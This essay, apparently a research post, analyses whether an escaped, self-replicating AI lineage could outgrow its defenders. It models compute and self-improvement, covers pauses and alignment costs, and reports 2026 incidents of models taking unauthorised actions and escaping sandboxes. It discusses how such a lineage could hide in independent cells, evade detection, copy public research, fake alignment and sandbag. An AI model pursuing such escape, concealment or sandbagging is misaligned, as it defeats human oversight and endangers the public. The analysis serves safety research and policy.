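Each chip can serve several agents at once, so a very successful criminal lineage might run tens of thousands of agents, as many as OpenAI ran in the test that led to the July incident. But its agents would be much weaker, and that test was one project at one company. Defenders as a whole have far more computing power, even if they use most of it for other things.

A large unreleased model would need much more hardware to start. If its weights took up 10 terabytes, the lineage would need at least 125 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to hold a single copy. These would cost about $2.7 million to $4.4 million a year at the $2.50 to $4 an hour each implied by Air and colleagues' prices. Storing the weights less precisely could halve the number of chips, perhaps with some loss of ability.

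Such a cluster could probably serve hundreds of agents, so each agent need not be very expensive. But the lineage needs the whole cluster to run even one. It could not start on two neglected university servers, and moving 10 terabytes out of a developer's network would be easier to notice than copying the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B. If it could not find enough hardware, it could use smaller open models, but it would lose the capability lead that made it so dangerous.

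A lineage that runs more agents can also steal more and pay for more chips, but it leaves more traces for investigators. A weaker model can be better value for a lineage that is short of money. AISI estimated that one attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money would buy about 70 attempts with the weaker model for each one with the stronger.

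### Small but hard to eliminate

People disagree about how far defenders could cut a lineage off from chips. Optimists point out that large purchases of computing power are easier to check than crimes are to prevent. Governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers and require chip sellers to track their chips. As new and better chips went mainly to verified customers, the lineage's share of the world's computing power would shrink.

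Pessimists reply that many chips are already in circulation and nobody tracks them. Some companies rent out powerful servers while asking few questions about identity, and a lineage could pay people to buy hardware for it. If one group of countries tightened its rules, others might keep looser ones to attract business. Identity checks may also be unreliable. Passing them is one of the early-stage tasks in RepliBench, and models do best at those stages.

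These positions are compatible because defenders could keep a lineage away from nearly all of the world's chips and still fail to find its last few copies. Suppose the lineage divides into 100 independent cells, each with its own hardware and security, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each cell within a year. On average, five cells survive the year, and the chance that defenders find all 100 is about 0.6%. Governments have had similar trouble with insurgent groups and criminal hacking networks.

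But the cells might not be independent. If they all ran the same model, they might make the same mistakes, and a trace that exposed one could help investigators find the others. Air and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, which would make it harder for a defender to recognise every copy by a single pattern. Running a model can also look like ordinary business, since many companies move large models between servers.

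The strongest reason to think that a lineage starts out weaker is therefore that it has fewer resources. Even a lineage with the best model in the world would have a tiny fraction of the defenders' computing power, and would have to use some of it to stay hidden. That makes it unlikely to beat the defenders in a long, direct contest, but limited computing power is less of an obstacle to a plan that needs only a few copies of the model.

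A few surviving copies could also become more dangerous without multiplying, by waiting for companies to publish better models that fit their hardware and switching to them. AISI notes that the future gap between open and closed models depends partly on whether developers keep publishing their best open models. If developers stopped, a hidden lineage would be limited to the last model it had downloaded, unless it could steal or build a better one.

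## Whether self-improvement lets a small lineage catch up

An escaped lineage that runs out of better models to steal or download might try to build one. Each successor could then help design the next, and a few copies on rented chips might end up ahead of everyone else. The argument that later escapes matter less depends on the assumption that this can't happen, because a lineage cannot grow faster than the defending side. The defenders' AI systems can also do AI research, and they have far more chips to do it with, so whether the lineage catches up depends on which side gains more when both improve themselves.

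### A simple equation for AI research

Economists often model research by assuming that more effort speeds up discovery, while each discovery makes the next one harder. The following equation applies this idea to AI software. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its parameters for an escaped lineage:

growth rate of *S* = θ(*SC*)^λ *S*^(−β).

*S* is software quality, the amount of research an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. *C* is the computing power a side devotes to research. Their product, *SC*, is the side's research effort, so doubling either one doubles the effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

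The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 41% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the rate of progress that the same effort produces.

When software quality doubles, research effort also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The feedback strength, *r* = λ/β, shows which effect is larger. If *r* is above 1, growth speeds up even if nobody adds chips. If *r* is 1, software quality grows exponentially at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, quality keeps improving, but its growth rate falls over time.

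### A lineage with 1% of the computing power

Suppose both sides start with equally good software, but the lineage has 1% of the defenders' computing power. Let *S* and the defenders' *C* equal 1 at the start, and let θ be 1 per year. The defenders' software then starts improving at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year.

In the first case, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.25. Each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 7%, and under the equation the defenders' software becomes infinitely good after ten years. Physical limits, which the equation leaves out, would stop any real system from reaching that point, but we can still compare how long each side would take to get there. The lineage has a hundredth of the defenders' computing power, and 100^0.5 is 10, so at any given software quality it improves at a tenth of their speed and would need 100 years.

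In the second case, λ is still 0.5 but β is 1, so *r* is 0.5. After *t* years, the defenders' software quality is (1 + *t*/2)² and the lineage's is (1 + *t*/20)². Neither side has runaway growth, and the lineage's software quality, as a share of the defenders', falls towards 1%.

| Years | Defenders, *r* = 1.25 | Lineage, *r* = 1.25 | Defenders, *r* = 0.5 | Lineage, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
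| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | about 1,000 | 1.7 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 10 | runaway point | 2.9 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 20 | past it | 9.3 | 121 | 4.0 |
| 100 | past it | runaway point | 2,601 | 36 |

In the second case, the lineage's research effort falls further behind than its software. Its effort starts at 1% of the defenders' because it has 1% of the chips. Once its software is also 1% as good, its effort is 0.01% of theirs.

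The size of the handicap depends on λ as well as on *r*. With λ at 0.1 and β at 0.08, *r* is still 1.25, but the lineage takes only 1.6 times as long as the defenders to reach the runaway point, because having a hundred times more chips is less of an advantage when extra effort adds little. For any λ above zero, though, self-improvement that is open to both sides keeps the larger side ahead, so to catch up, a lineage needs some advantage that the defenders lack.

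A small lineage may not need to catch up to cause a catastrophe. If defenders leave a weakness open for years, the capability needed to cause one stays the same, and even a lineage whose software improves only twofold in a decade could reach it.

### Secrets, copying and ceilings

The lineage might make a discovery that immediately makes its software ten times better. Even if the defenders never learn of it, their software would still overtake the lineage's after 2.3 years in the first case and 4.8 years in the second. To keep a lasting lead, the lineage would need a better way of doing research, which would raise θ for the lineage alone. With λ at 0.5, a tenfold increase in θ would exactly cancel its shortage of chips.

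The defenders would probably find such a method first. If the chance of finding it in any month grows with the square root of research effort, the defenders' chance is ten times the lineage's, and the lineage finds it first about one time in eleven. But even a temporary lead is worrying, because two years may be long enough to carry out an attack.

Copying is a more dependable way to keep up. A hidden lineage can use the research that defenders publish without publishing any of its own. Suppose the lineage adopts each of the defenders' improvements after a year. When *r* is 0.5, its software is 84% as good as theirs after ten years, and the gap keeps closing. When *r* is 1.25, its software is 16% as good after five years and 0.1% as good after nine. Copying therefore works when progress is slowing down but fails when it is accelerating. Copying alone cannot put a lineage ahead, although a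 lineage that copied everything and kept one large discovery to itself might lead for a while. Defenders can limit copying by keeping their best methods secret, but this slows down one another's research.

A ceiling on software quality would help the lineage too. If software could become at most ten times better than it is at the start, the defenders would reach the ceiling in 2.1 years in the first case and 4.3 in the second. The lineage would need 21 and 43 years, or much less if it could copy the defenders' software. At the ceiling, its software would be as good as theirs, but it would still have only 1% of the chips, so the ceiling would help most with a plan that needs only a few excellent copies of the AI.

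Some methods have little room to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Progress can also stall if AI speeds up only part of the work. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, eliminating one step's computing needs only doubles the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the step AI hasn't sped up becomes the bottleneck.

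### Estimates of the feedback strength

A "software intelligence explosion" is an acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, without more chips. Whether this can happen depends on whether *r* is above 1, which the evidence does not settle. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns to research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success. The estimates fall on both sides of 1 and have very wide uncertainty ranges. The paper attributes much of this to poor data on research inputs and outputs.

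Past progress in AI software gives one reason to doubt an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, which estimate that this progress does not accelerate when research effort stays constant. An explosion would need an additional feedback loop, in which better AI systems do more of the research.

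Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of that loop by multiplying three factors. The first is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much research effort rises when a model gains one point on Epoch AI's capability index. The third is how much a model's score rises as algorithms become more efficient. They put this at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

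They test this by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's own staff estimated that an AI model roughly quadrupled their productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Multiplying the three factors gives an *r* of about 0.56. In the illustrative equation, better software adds to research effort one for one, so the last two factors cancel and *r* equals the return to research.

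The result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make *r* even lower. But they think each additional point now helps research more than it used to. They note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to AI systems writing code for the company rose 100-fold in six months.

The estimate of *r* is also sensitive to how fast efficiency has grown. Anson Ho more recently estimated that it grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and *r* about 1.2, which is enough for an explosion. This additional calculation probably overstates *r*, since the surge in AI coding suggests that research effort has been growing faster too, but it shows that the present data cannot rule out an *r* above 1.

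Forecasters have mostly thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

When *r* is above 1, the side with more chips extends its lead faster. A high *r* therefore doesn't help a small lineage by itself, but it could if the defenders paused while the lineage continued.

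### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run their AI assistants. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on work other than the final training of its released models. If ideas are useless without experiments, a lineage with few chips will be unable to use many of its agents' ideas, however brilliant the agents are.

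In the extreme case, only the number of experiments limits research. Better software then no longer adds to research effort, so (*SC*)^λ in the equation becomes *C*^λ. The runaway point disappears, and both sides improve more slowly. With β at 0.4, the lineage's software falls towards 0.3% of the quality of the defenders'. With β at 1, it falls only to 10%, compared with 1% in the original equation. A strict bottleneck can narrow a lineage's disadvantage because the defenders can no longer use their early lead to extend it.

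Nobody knows how strict the bottleneck is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to estimate how far researchers can replace experiments with more thinking. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive.

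Some direct evidence comes from a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents as quickly using up the easiest improvements. People cost more at first, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but further spending on them kept producing gains for longer.

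A small criminal operation could afford a few thousand dollars, so a lineage could make the easy improvements almost as well as a large company. But when the agents get stuck, the defenders have human researchers who can continue the work, while the lineage would have to hire or deceive some. The test covered one optimisation task, and better agents may get further before they stop.

Data may be another obstacle. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as better-filtered training text. A hidden lineage might have to steal or make the new training material that a developer can pay experts to write.

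Getting better at AI research also need not make a lineage better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in fields where a computer can check the answer quickly. A lineage could therefore become much better at speeding up code without becoming much better at running a laboratory or persuading strangers to help it. Its hacking would probably improve too, since an attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within minutes.

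### Whether gains at large scale reach a small lineage

If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for training, a lineage with 1% of the computing power used to train today's best model will eventually be able to train an equally capable one. How long this takes depends on how much the requirement falls each year.

Several groups have estimated that gain. Ho and colleagues reported in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, grows about threefold a year. Lermen (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that they estimated the required computing power halves every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Whitfill and colleagues later put the gain for the whole training process at 3.5 times, and Anson Ho put it at ten. Hans Gundlach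 and colleagues found that the rate differs by model size. The last column of the table is an additional calculation that assumes the lineage can use every improvement.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years until 1% of the computing power is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3 times | 4.2 |
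| Whitfill and colleagues, all training | 3.5 times | 3.7 |
| Ho (2026), all training | 10 times | 2.0 |

The defenders would keep improving too. Lermen combines the eight-month halving with an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, and finds that effective compute doubles about every 3.7 months. If a lineage copied every algorithmic advance but gained no chips, its effective compute would double only every eight months. After two years, the lineage's effective compute would have grown 8-fold and the defenders' about 86-fold.

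Gundlach's figures suggest the lineage would do worse than this. Over four years, a gain of 2.5 times a year multiplies efficiency by 39, while a gain of 1.5 times a year multiplies it by 5. Many advances help only in large training runs, so a lineage that copied them would gain much less from them than the developer that invented them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which *A* is the quality of the best known algorithms and *T* is the computing power available for training. A model's capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. Once *A* reaches *T*, better algorithms don't help without more computing power. If both sides know algorithms with an *A* of 1,000, but the defenders have a *T* of 100 and the lineage has a *T* of 1, the defenders' capability is 10,000 and the lineage's is 1. A hundredfold difference in computing power therefore produces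 a ten-thousandfold difference in capability.

However, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were looking for such methods. A developer whose supply of chips grows every year has little reason to study how to do more with a few chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed computing power might discover algorithms that make ever better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, now takes about 1/700 of the time it took then, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. This is far more than Gundlach's estimate for small models, so the gains at small scale may be large when people look for them.

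A small lineage would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and it could plausibly make discoveries there that it keeps private. But it would be searching with few chips, and universities publish many discoveries of the same kind for everyone to use. Gains found at large scale only partly carry over to a small lineage, so it would have to find or copy other methods to make up the difference.

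### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

The equation assumes that a lineage can spend all its computing power on research without interruption. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, disputes this in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*. He argues that an escaped AI has to hide from people and other AI systems, improve itself to gain an advantage, and gather money, chips and allies, and that these tasks conflict. Large training runs and gathering resources both make the AI easier to notice, and gathering resources also takes effort away from research. If the AI only hides, it does not catch up with its rivals.

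Turchin accepts that an AI could do the tasks in turn, hiding for a period and training a successor later. This would work if nothing else changed in the meantime, but the AI is competing with every other AI project. Turchin compares it to a startup that also has to conceal its owner and its goals. Turchin thinks an AI that pretends to be aligned and allies itself with the head of a large AI company has better prospects, because it gets computing power without having to hide.

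The equation gives a rough idea of how much the other two tasks slow the lineage down. In the first case, a lineage with 1% of the chips needed 100 years to reach the runaway point. If it does research only a third of the time, it needs 300. If it divides its chips equally among the three tasks and works on them all at once, it needs only about 173, because a third of the chips produces more than half of the progress when λ is 0.5. Dividing the chips is better than taking turns, unless training a successor needs all of them at once. Both arrangements slow the lineage, but by a smaller factor than having so few chips does.

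A reader replied to Turchin that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at several smaller AI companies, such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin called this a good point but answered that the companies' data-centre providers presumably know who their customers are. A company can hide what it is training even if its investors, landlord and chip supplier know it exists, but a lineage would also have to hide its identity. It could do so only by using a convincing front company or a supplier that does little to check its customers.

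Turchin's claim that a lineage must improve itself to have any chance is weaker, because the lineage could switch to better open models instead. Turchin is also writing about taking over the world. A lineage that aimed only at destruction would need fewer resources, so the three tasks would conflict less.

### Fear of a successor

A lineage might also decide against building a successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it feels anything.

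His example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The stronger AI starts taking apart the computers its maker runs on. Giving the stronger AI the same goal might not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, the two compete for the same metal, and the stronger one is better at getting it.

The first AI also cannot simply copy its goals into the second. Training rewards certain results, but a system may learn to value something else that occurred alongside them. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An AI's real goals are spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read, so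 the AI could not find them to copy them.

Salib thinks an AI would acquire three abilities in this order: recognising that a successor is dangerous, building one, and aligning it. He considers this order by far the most likely because each ability seems to require most of the one before. Most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI roughly as capable as a person would therefore stop improving itself until it could align the result. An escaped lineage would then stay for a long time at a level that defenders could handle more easily.

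The delay could be long because, according to Lermen, automated research is better at capabilities, where a test can score the result, than at alignment, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. A lineage also could not rely on testing its successor, because a successor that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. When researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during tests, they found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though it said so in only about 1%.

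Salib concedes several exceptions. An AI might fail to see the danger, or solve alignment first. Or it might be in an arms race, in which every AI would prefer that nobody improved but none dares to stop. He thinks AI systems could cooperate to avoid such a race better than people can, for example by showing one another their code, and that they might even sabotage human research to slow it. These measures seem unlikely to spare a lineage the race, because the defending side has strong reasons to keep improving.

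A lineage that defenders are about to find has less reason to fear that a successor would turn against it, so it might gamble on building one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lineage has a 5% chance of achieving its goals without a successor. If a successor would have a 30% chance of achieving its own goals and a 50% chance of sharing the lineage's, building it would raise the lineage's chance to 15%.

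Salib's argument also applies only to systems that have lasting goals and plan to protect them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been working on tasks OpenAI gave them, and such an AI might keep improving its successors out of habit or because somebody told it to. AI systems already help develop newer models. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. This is only weak evidence against Salib, since people direct the work and the systems may have no stake in the outcome.

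Some improvements carry less risk for the lineage. Earlier copies can leave notes for later ones, as they did in Anthropic's test, and the lineage can write better tools or make its code run faster. None of this changes the weights, so it is less likely to change the goals. Salib thinks two similar options, copying and faster hardware, still carry some risk. Copies with self-centred goals would compete with one another, and a much faster AI might come to want different things. But these dangers are smaller than those of training a new model, so fear of the risks would probably slow a lineage's self-improvement without stopping it.

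The defenders' own work could also cause the brake to fail. If they learned how to make a successor keep its maker's goals and published the method, a lineage could use it too. The method would make it safe for defenders to build more capable systems, but it would also remove the lineage's main reason for not building more capable successors.

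## How the defending side can lose its lead

A lineage with few chips stays behind only while the defenders make progress. The argument that later escapes matter less therefore also depends on its fourth premise, that the defending side keeps advancing and its AI systems stay aligned. Developers might stop because they no longer trust their own models, or they might lose months making each new model safe. They might also finish on time with systems that have the same faults as the one that escaped.

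### How long a pause would have to last

An escape is a reason for developers to pause, since it suggests that they do not control what they are building. But the escaped AI's lineage would not pause. A government can inspect a company's offices, question its staff and check its data-centre contract, but the lineage has no employees and hides its servers. If every developer obeyed a pause, the lineage could be the only AI still improving.

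The research equation gives a rough estimate of how long the defenders would have to pause for a lineage to reach the runaway point first. If *r* is 1.25 and λ is 0.5, a lineage with 1% of the defenders' computing power takes ten times as long as they do to make any given improvement. Suppose the defenders pause one year short of the runaway point, when the lineage's software is as good as theirs. The lineage then needs ten years to reach that point, so it gets there first only if the pause lasts more than nine years. With 10% of the defenders' computing power, it needs about 3.2 years, so a pause of more than about 2.2 years is enough.

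But the lineage's software is better than the defenders' from the first day of the pause, and a temporary lead may be enough for it to cause a catastrophe.

| | Lineage with 1% of the computing power | Lineage with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Its software after a one-year pause, compared with the defenders' | 2.9 times as good | 45 times as good |
| Time the defenders then need to catch up | about 6 weeks | about 5.5 months |
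| Pause after which its software quality times its chips exceeds theirs | 3.7 years | 8 months |
| Pause after which it reaches the runaway point first | 9 years | 2.2 years |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the defenders stop one month short of the runaway point instead of one year, the nine years become nine months. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.08, extra chips help so little that a seven-month pause is enough even for a lineage with 1% of the chips. However, a lineage whose software starts six months behind needs the defenders to pause for 14 years.

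A pause can also slow the lineage. It may cut off the supply of better open models. A society that can enforce a pause by inspecting data centres and tracking chip sales could also use those powers to keep chips from the lineage.

Defensive work can continue while training is paused. In the earlier example of a two-year delay in building defences, the frontier gained 10 points a year and the newest model's margin was 10 points. If training stops but defensive work continues, the defences catch up with the existing models within two years and the margin grows to 30 points. A lineage that escaped at the start of the pause and gained one point a year would still be 28 points short by then. It would cancel the benefit of the pause only if it improved as fast as the whole frontier did before the pause.

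### When the shutdown includes the defenders

Players in a role-playing exercise in Washington, D.C., based on AI 2027, chose a much broader shutdown. They included AI experts and people with government experience. When an AI in the game openly turned against them, they had servers unplugged around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and rebuild its power. One participant later wrote that it hadn't helped that they had switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the hidden one.

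The exercise is weak evidence of how a real lineage would fare, because the players' verdict is an opinion about a game and the AI they imagined was superintelligent. It does illustrate a plausible mistake, in that the shutdown removed the AI's opponents but was too slow to stop the AI from getting away.

The participant also asked whether defenders would have to keep building more powerful AI indefinitely in case a lineage was hiding. The research equation suggests that they could go much more slowly. To improve as fast as a lineage with equally good software, they need only spend as much computing power on research as it does. If the lineage has 1% as much computing power as the defenders, they could spend 10% of theirs on research, improve about three times as fast, and use the rest to find its copies and repair the flaws it might exploit. But they would have to guess how much computing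 power a hidden lineage had. The lineage might also find a much better research method, so the defenders would want to be able to return to full speed at short notice.

Some defences also keep working without better AI. An air filter removes a pathogen regardless of which model designed the pathogen, and a repaired flaw stays repaired. Every stronger model that is trained could also escape. A hidden lineage of old models would therefore be a poor reason to train a new model that would be more dangerous if it escaped, unless the old lineage was close to having the capability needed to cause a catastrophe.

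The participant also doubted that people could win if they let their AI systems follow only simple, predictable orders. A lineage acting at superhuman speed might win while the defending AIs waited for instructions. Defenders could authorise some actions in advance, such as letting an AI disconnect a suspicious server but not attack someone else's. This would save time in the most common cases without giving AI control of the whole defence.

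### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The pauses of 2026 were much narrower than the shutdown in the game. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by stopping its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

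OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a new model with possibly critical hacking ability. The company moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. tbreak noted that customers could still use the released models because the pause covered training, not inference.

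Anthropic made similar choices after its own models attacked real systems. In one of these incidents, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OODA Loop reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and that some remained paused at the end of August. Anthropic also stopped outside groups from testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests.

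Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 Anthropic product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, that researchers who normally work on pretraining took on security and safeguards, and that product teams stopped developing new features. According to Gizmodo, the shift to defensive work had begun in April, before the incidents became public, and took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

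In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as training, for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it made an exception for defence, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it had its strongest models try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

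The exercise also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

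So defenders can stop training and still use AI for defence. But most of this work protected the developers' own systems, and the suspension of outside testing may have left others knowing less about the models' hacking abilities. The pauses were also short. If *r* is 1.25 in the equation, defenders would need less than two days to make up for a two-week pause against a lineage with 1% of their computing power. Other developers could also keep working while OpenAI or Anthropic paused.

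A long pause across the industry would test the premise much harder. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Any such agreement would have to define which uses of AI count as defence, which is hard because the models best at finding gaps in a sandbox are also the ones developers most want to keep inside it. Banning the use of these models would repeat the players' mistake, but exempting all security research might allow developers to train models that are better at hacking.

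### The cost of an aligned system

Even without a pause, an aligned system could arrive too late. Developers give up time or performance to make a system aligned, and Kokotajlo expects this to set a company back by more than three months. In a fast takeoff, he thinks aligned systems probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead, since the leading AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would still need aligned AI.

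Davidson thinks six months would matter little because a takeover and physical defences would both take years. He also concluded from Buterin's essay that if a company slightly behind the leader can still defend the world, it matters less if others fail at alignment. In that case, he thinks, merging every project into one is riskier, because that one might fail.

Part of the disagreement is about how much AI improves in six months. In the research equation with *r* at 1.25, the same lag corresponds to very different gaps in capability at different times. The table compares two developers with equal computing power.

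| Leader's time to the runaway point | Leader's advantage in software with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 years | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 9 times | 58 times |

Kokotajlo is referring to the last row, where six months could separate two very different kinds of opponent. Davidson replies that even an AI with software 58 times as good has to wait for factories to build its machines. This is a good reply if the attacker needs to build as much as the defender, but it fails if the attacker uses a pathogen that a small laboratory could make.

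Kokotajlo also distinguishes between surviving a first strike and winning the war that follows. In his example, France protects its power grid against superintelligent hacking but still has to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Air filters and secure software could prevent a sudden defeat, but they would not remove the attacker.

An escaped lineage has no such factories, so a six-month lead helps it less. Suppose the best aligned system is six months behind the model that escaped, but the lineage has only 1% of the defenders' computing power. If λ is 0.5, the defenders catch up in about 6.7 months, or 8.8 months if the lineage has 10%. The danger is mostly in those months, when the lineage has better software and the defenders may not know what it can do. An AI that stays inside a trusted developer could keep its lead much longer because it would have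 the developer's chips.

OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. If a developer used all its research computing power for monitored inference, the same chips would do about 17% less research. With λ at 0.5, progress would be about 9% slower, so a year's progress would take five weeks longer. Adding OpenAI's two pauses brings the delay to about two months, less than Kokotajlo expected.

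But this covers only watching models and restricting what they can reach. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to make a very capable model reliably want what its overseers want, or whether more time would be enough. The slowdown could also be much greater if a developer discovers a serious fault late. EleutherAI estimates that in AI 2027's hopeful ending, regaining control means slowing AI progress to about a tenth of its pace in the other ending. If λ is 0.5, an escaped lineage with equally good software and 1% of the defenders' computing power would then improve about as fast as they do.

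### Defenders with the same faults

Davidson's case for having several independent developers depends on them making different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four companies has a 30% chance of producing an aligned system. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. If all four use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is only 30%.

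Demski thinks the second case is closer to the truth. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, he argued that even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading companies, they would train AI with similar methods on similar data. He added that text written by one AI can end up in another's training data and make the second AI behave like the first.

The incidents of 2026 give his view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, yet models from both attacked real systems during security tests. This doesn't prove that the models share a fault, because the tests were also similar and the developers had switched off safeguards for them. Copies and close relatives can go further and cooperate, as when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without being told to. They seem to have cooperated because they faced the same obstacle in their tests, not out of loyalty to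 one another. A defending system would normally have a different task from the lineage it was hunting, so it would have less reason to join in.

A misaligned defensive AI could cause more damage by doing its job badly. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that conspicuously funds many promising defensive projects, but not the ones that would stop it from taking over. He compares it to OpenAI, whose leaders, he argues, would put serious resources into better corporate governance if they cared greatly about preventing a concentration of power. Few people treat the lack of such an effort as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus that the company should make it. Employees might excuse an AI's omissions in the same way.

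Davidson answered that sandbagging, or doing deliberately poor work, is risky for the AI. If people catch it missing an idea it should have found, they can train it not to hold back, and might remove its misalignment too. He hoped such training would carry over to other tasks. But the training could also teach the model to hold back only where nobody can check.

Finnveden thought that Davidson's plan could have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it, and compared this to a government and most of civil society jointly pressuring OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about rivals and terrorists, while only a few junior employees had doubts. They therefore disagreed largely about whether leaders would look for sabotage before they had evidence of it.

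Experience in 2026 suggests that they should, because their usual tests can miss serious faults. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. It has since added tests, including an impossible hacking task to see whether a model looks for a forbidden way out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

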